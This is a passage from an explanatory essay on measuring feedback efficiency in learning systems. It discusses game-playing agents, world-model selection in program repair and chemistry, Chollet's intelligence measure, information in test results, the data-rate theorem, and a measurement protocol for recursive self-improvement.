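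Memento 3, using Claude Opus 5 as its language model, completed all 25 of the benchmark's public games in 7,518 actions, 44% of the human total of 17,135. Its average score was 100, 59.3 points above Claude Opus 5's score in the standard set-up. The researchers could refine the system on these games because they are public, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on hidden games.

A program can reproduce everything the agent has seen and still be wrong. If every wall so far has been in column 7, the rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well. An agent with the wrong rule may never discover the mistake if its plans never lead to a wall in another column. To address this, Zhao and colleagues tried keeping two rulebooks that shared the same evidence but could lead to different plans. On the game that took humans the most actions, this reduced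 the agent's actions from 899 to 597. They tried it on only that game, so it is unclear how general the saving is.

*RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to feedback from software tests and chemistry experiments. Its system proposes several actions, uses a world model to predict their results, and tries only the most promising. In one experiment, a language model with fixed parameters repaired faulty programs. It wrote four possible repairs in each of up to three rounds, and a selection method chose which one to run. The table shows the results for 200 programming problems, each attempted three times. The last column shows the number of test calls divided by the success rate.

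| Selection method | Problems solved | Test calls per problem | Test calls per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.0% | 3.72 | 14.3 |
| Checker without a world model | 26.3% | 3.72 | 14.1 |
| Fixed world model | 29.2% | 3.71 | 12.7 |
| World model updated from test results | 31.2% | 3.72 | 11.9 |

The gains are small. The 95% confidence interval for the fixed world model's advantage over the checker is 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points, and the paper gives no interval for the further gain from updating. The count includes only tests run during repair and leaves out the data the world model learned from beforehand.

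In chemistry, the system looked for the conditions, such as the catalyst and solvent, that gave the highest yield in a reaction that joins two molecules. After 40 experiments its best yield averaged 96.15%, compared with 82.16% for Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. In a different set of reactions, the system's best yield after 20 experiments was 93.0%, compared with 87.5% for Bayesian optimisation. However, the system's predictor was built from a model that had already learned from other chemical reactions, so part of its advantage may come from that earlier data rather than from better use of the new results.

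### Allowing for what the learner already knows

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, proposed a measure that takes earlier knowledge into account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). On this view, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, and leaving out some weights, the formula is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty/(priors + experience)

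Each quantity is a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the part the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that doesn't follow from the training examples.

Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. A learner with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3 has an efficiency of 0.5/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.25. A learner with priors of 0.7 needs only 0.1 of experience, but its efficiency is 0.5/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 0.63. The second learner needs a third as much experience but scores half as high, because its priors already contain most of the solution.

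Researchers can't calculate this measure exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. The ARC tests instead try to limit the advantage of prior knowledge, such as facts and vocabulary, by using abstract puzzles that require only basic concepts. A large language model may still benefit from having read about many games and puzzles.

The Pong results show how much the treatment of earlier data can matter. Memento 3 learned to win 21–0 from 9,504 frames, while EfficientZero used 400,000 and scored slightly lower. But EfficientZero started without any training, while Memento 3 started with a pretrained language model. Suppose that model had learned from 15 trillion tokens of text, as Llama 3 did, and count each token or frame as one observation:

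| | Memento 3 | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|
| New observations | 9,504 | 400,000 |
| Earlier observations | 15 trillion (assumed) | 0 |
| Ranking by new observations | 1 | 2 |
| Ranking by all observations | 2 | 1 |

Counting all the pretraining data against Pong would be unfair, because the same language model can do many other tasks. If it saved as many observations on every task as it does on Pong, the total saved would equal the observations used in pretraining after about 38 million tasks. This counts each Atari frame as one observation. A frame has 33,600 pixels, and if each pixel counts as an observation, the number falls to about 1,100 tasks.

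Each ranking is correct for a different purpose. A laboratory that already has the language model should count only new observations, because it wants to know how much more data the next task will take. Someone comparing the learning methods should also count the pretraining data. For recursive self-improvement, the amount of new feedback is usually more relevant, because each generation can inherit the data that earlier ones collected.

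The target score can affect the ranking too. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest of the ARC tests, where Claude Opus 5 scores 97.5%. The small network needs far less data in total than Claude Opus 5 to reach a target of 40%, but it never reaches 90%.

### Counting bits

One interaction can reveal a lot and another almost nothing, so some researchers count bits instead. If a learner has a probability p of passing a test, the average information in the result is

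−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of passing | Average information per result (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

The figures are the same for a 90% chance of passing as for a 10% chance, because a likely pass gives as little information as an equally likely failure. At a 1% chance, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 out of 100 results are failures that carry 0.014 bits each.

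Well-chosen experiments can greatly reduce the feedback needed. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a fault. Identifying that change takes 10 bits of information. Testing the program after each change in turn takes about 512 tests on average, but testing first after change 512 halves the possibilities, so the result provides one full bit. Halving the remaining possibilities with each further test finds the fault in 10 tests.

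A model that passes 99% of its tests learns as little from each result as one that passes 1%. Unless its tasks become harder as it improves, it may need more and more results for each further gain, which complicates the essay's prediction that more intelligent agents need less input per improvement. R-Zero's Challenger dealt with this problem by writing questions on which about half the Solver's answers agreed.

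Reinforcement learning seems to provide little information, because a language model may write a very long answer and then get feedback only on whether it was right. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a 2025 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take people about an hour and a half and that a model completes half the time. If each attempt takes more than a million tokens, training on the results provides less than one bit of information per million tokens. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. The essay estimates the difference in information per token at roughly a millionfold.

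Yet reinforcement learning can improve a language model quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that strong gains sometimes appear within ten training steps. If each step used 1,000 attempts, ten steps would supply at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of uncompressed text. The post suggests that most of the information in pretraining concerns the exact wording of text, while the few bits from reinforcement learning concern success at the task, but it describes this explanation as speculative.

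The same post argues that a few bits are enough only if the model is already close to a solution. Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to use its knowledge better, but could not teach it language from nothing. Learners that started from scratch on Atari games needed enormous amounts of play. The number of bits in a pass-or-fail result therefore limits how much a learner can find out from it, but not how much the learner's score can improve.

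The one-bit limit also applies only when the learner sees just the final result. An error message that identifies the faulty line carries more information than a message that only reports failure, and a screen in ARC-AGI-3 shows 4,096 cells. Much of this information may be irrelevant, so counting all of it could greatly overstate the useful feedback.

### The minimum rate for an unstable system

For one kind of task, control theory gives the exact minimum feedback, in bits. Suppose a controller has to keep a quantity near a target, and each step multiplies any deviation by a factor of *a*. The controller's only information about the quantity is a message of *R* bits per step.

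If the controller knows that the deviation lies in a range of width w, one step later the range has grown to a × w. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so at best it narrows the range to

a × w/2^R

The range keeps growing if 2^R is less than a. Random disturbances also widen it at every step, so R has to be greater than log₂ a to keep the range bounded. For a = 2, the threshold is 1 bit per step, and for a = 1.1 it is about 0.14.

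A system can have several multipliers, one for each independent way in which it can deviate. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the general condition, which they credit to Nair and Evans:

R > log₂|a₁| + log₂|a₂| + …

The sum includes only multipliers of at least 1 in size, because deviations with smaller multipliers shrink on their own. A system with multipliers of 0.5, 1.1 and 2 therefore needs more than 1.14 bits per step. This result is called the data-rate theorem.

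*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* proves that if a system multiplies deviations by a single number a at each step, a controller that receives one of M possible messages per step can stabilize it only if M is greater than a. Suppose a = 1.1 and the controller receives occasional yes-or-no messages, so M = 2. Over seven steps a deviation grows by a factor of 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, which is less than 2, so one message every seven steps is enough. One message every eight steps is too few, because the deviation grows by a factor of about 2.14 in that time.

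This minimum depends on the system, not on the controller's intelligence. Even a controller with a perfect model of an unstable system needs this much feedback, because disturbances add new information that cannot be derived from the model. The essay's idea that better models bring the required input close to zero therefore fails for this kind of task, unless the agent can make the system more stable.

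When the largest multiplier is 1, the minimum rate is zero, and any positive rate is enough. This fits the Kalman filter example, where any regular schedule of position fixes kept the error bounded. In GraphCast, a small error grows by a factor of 1.19 per six-hour step, so keeping one independent kind of error bounded takes at least a quarter of a bit per step, or one bit a day. A weather forecast has many independent kinds of error, so keeping it on track takes far more.

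The theorem covers much less than the essay's argument:

- It keeps the deviation within some limit, but that limit may be too large to be useful. Greater accuracy takes more bits.
- The messages have to contain what the controller needs. A sensor that measures the wrong thing doesn't help, however many bits it sends.
- The basic version applies to linear systems whose multipliers the controller already knows. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies controllers that know them only approximately.
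- It gives a rate for keeping a system where it is. Learning a new skill is a different problem, and the theorem sets no minimum for that.

### A practical protocol

No single unit suits chess, robotics and AI research, so a combined score for feedback efficiency would depend mostly on arbitrary conversions. Researchers can still make useful comparisons within one field if they measure in the same way each time:

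1. They choose the tasks and the target score in advance, and keep the test tasks out of training.
2. They record the learner's starting score and what it already has, such as a pretrained model, recordings of experts or the rules of a game.
3. They count every outside signal and list each kind separately, such as actions, correct answers, test runs, experiments and help from people.
4. They report earlier data and computing power separately from new feedback.
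5. They repeat the process several times and plot the score against the total feedback used so far.

Step 3 should include feedback that guides training without directly entering the training data. Chen and colleagues, for example, left test episodes out of their figure of about 6% new interaction. Memento 3's count of 9,504 Pong frames seems to have a similar omission. Learning stopped when the system won a separate test game 21–0, and the shortest 21–0 win in the final evaluation took 13,432 frames. Adding one game of that length more than doubles the total, although it is still about a seventeenth of EfficientZero's.

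Two robots that need 1,000 attempts each may still have very different costs, because of the supervision and wear that Luo and colleagues describe.

Cui and colleagues usefully record four kinds of evidence separately: fixed rule checks, predictions from learned models, results from specialised simulators, and real measurements. Predictions from the learner's own model shouldn't count as external feedback, but exact rule checks can.

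A plot of score against external feedback is more informative than a single number because the amount of feedback needed for each gain changes as a learner improves. Feedback that brings quick gains at first may later bring almost none. The line goes straight up if the score rises during practice without external feedback, as Dreamer 4's did, and falls if the learner forgets or collapses.

In RSI-Anything's laboratory-planning test, five successive versions of a model scored 21.8%, 38.0%, 42.0%, 44.6% and 46.0%. The gains shrank, but the paper doesn't report how much feedback each version used. If later versions used much less, the feedback needed per percentage point may have stayed the same or even fallen.

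To study recursive self-improvement, researchers would repeat the protocol for each generation, with new tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose three generations of an AI research system each have to improve a small model by the same amount, with these invented results:

| Generation | Experiments needed | Computing power per experiment | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
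| 2 | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 200 | 9 | 1,800 |

The system becomes twice as efficient in its use of experiments with each generation, as in the most favourable case for an intelligence explosion. However, each generation's improvement takes 50% more computing power than the last. Progress can still accelerate if the laboratory can run the larger experiments just as quickly, but it will slow down if the laboratory is short of chips.
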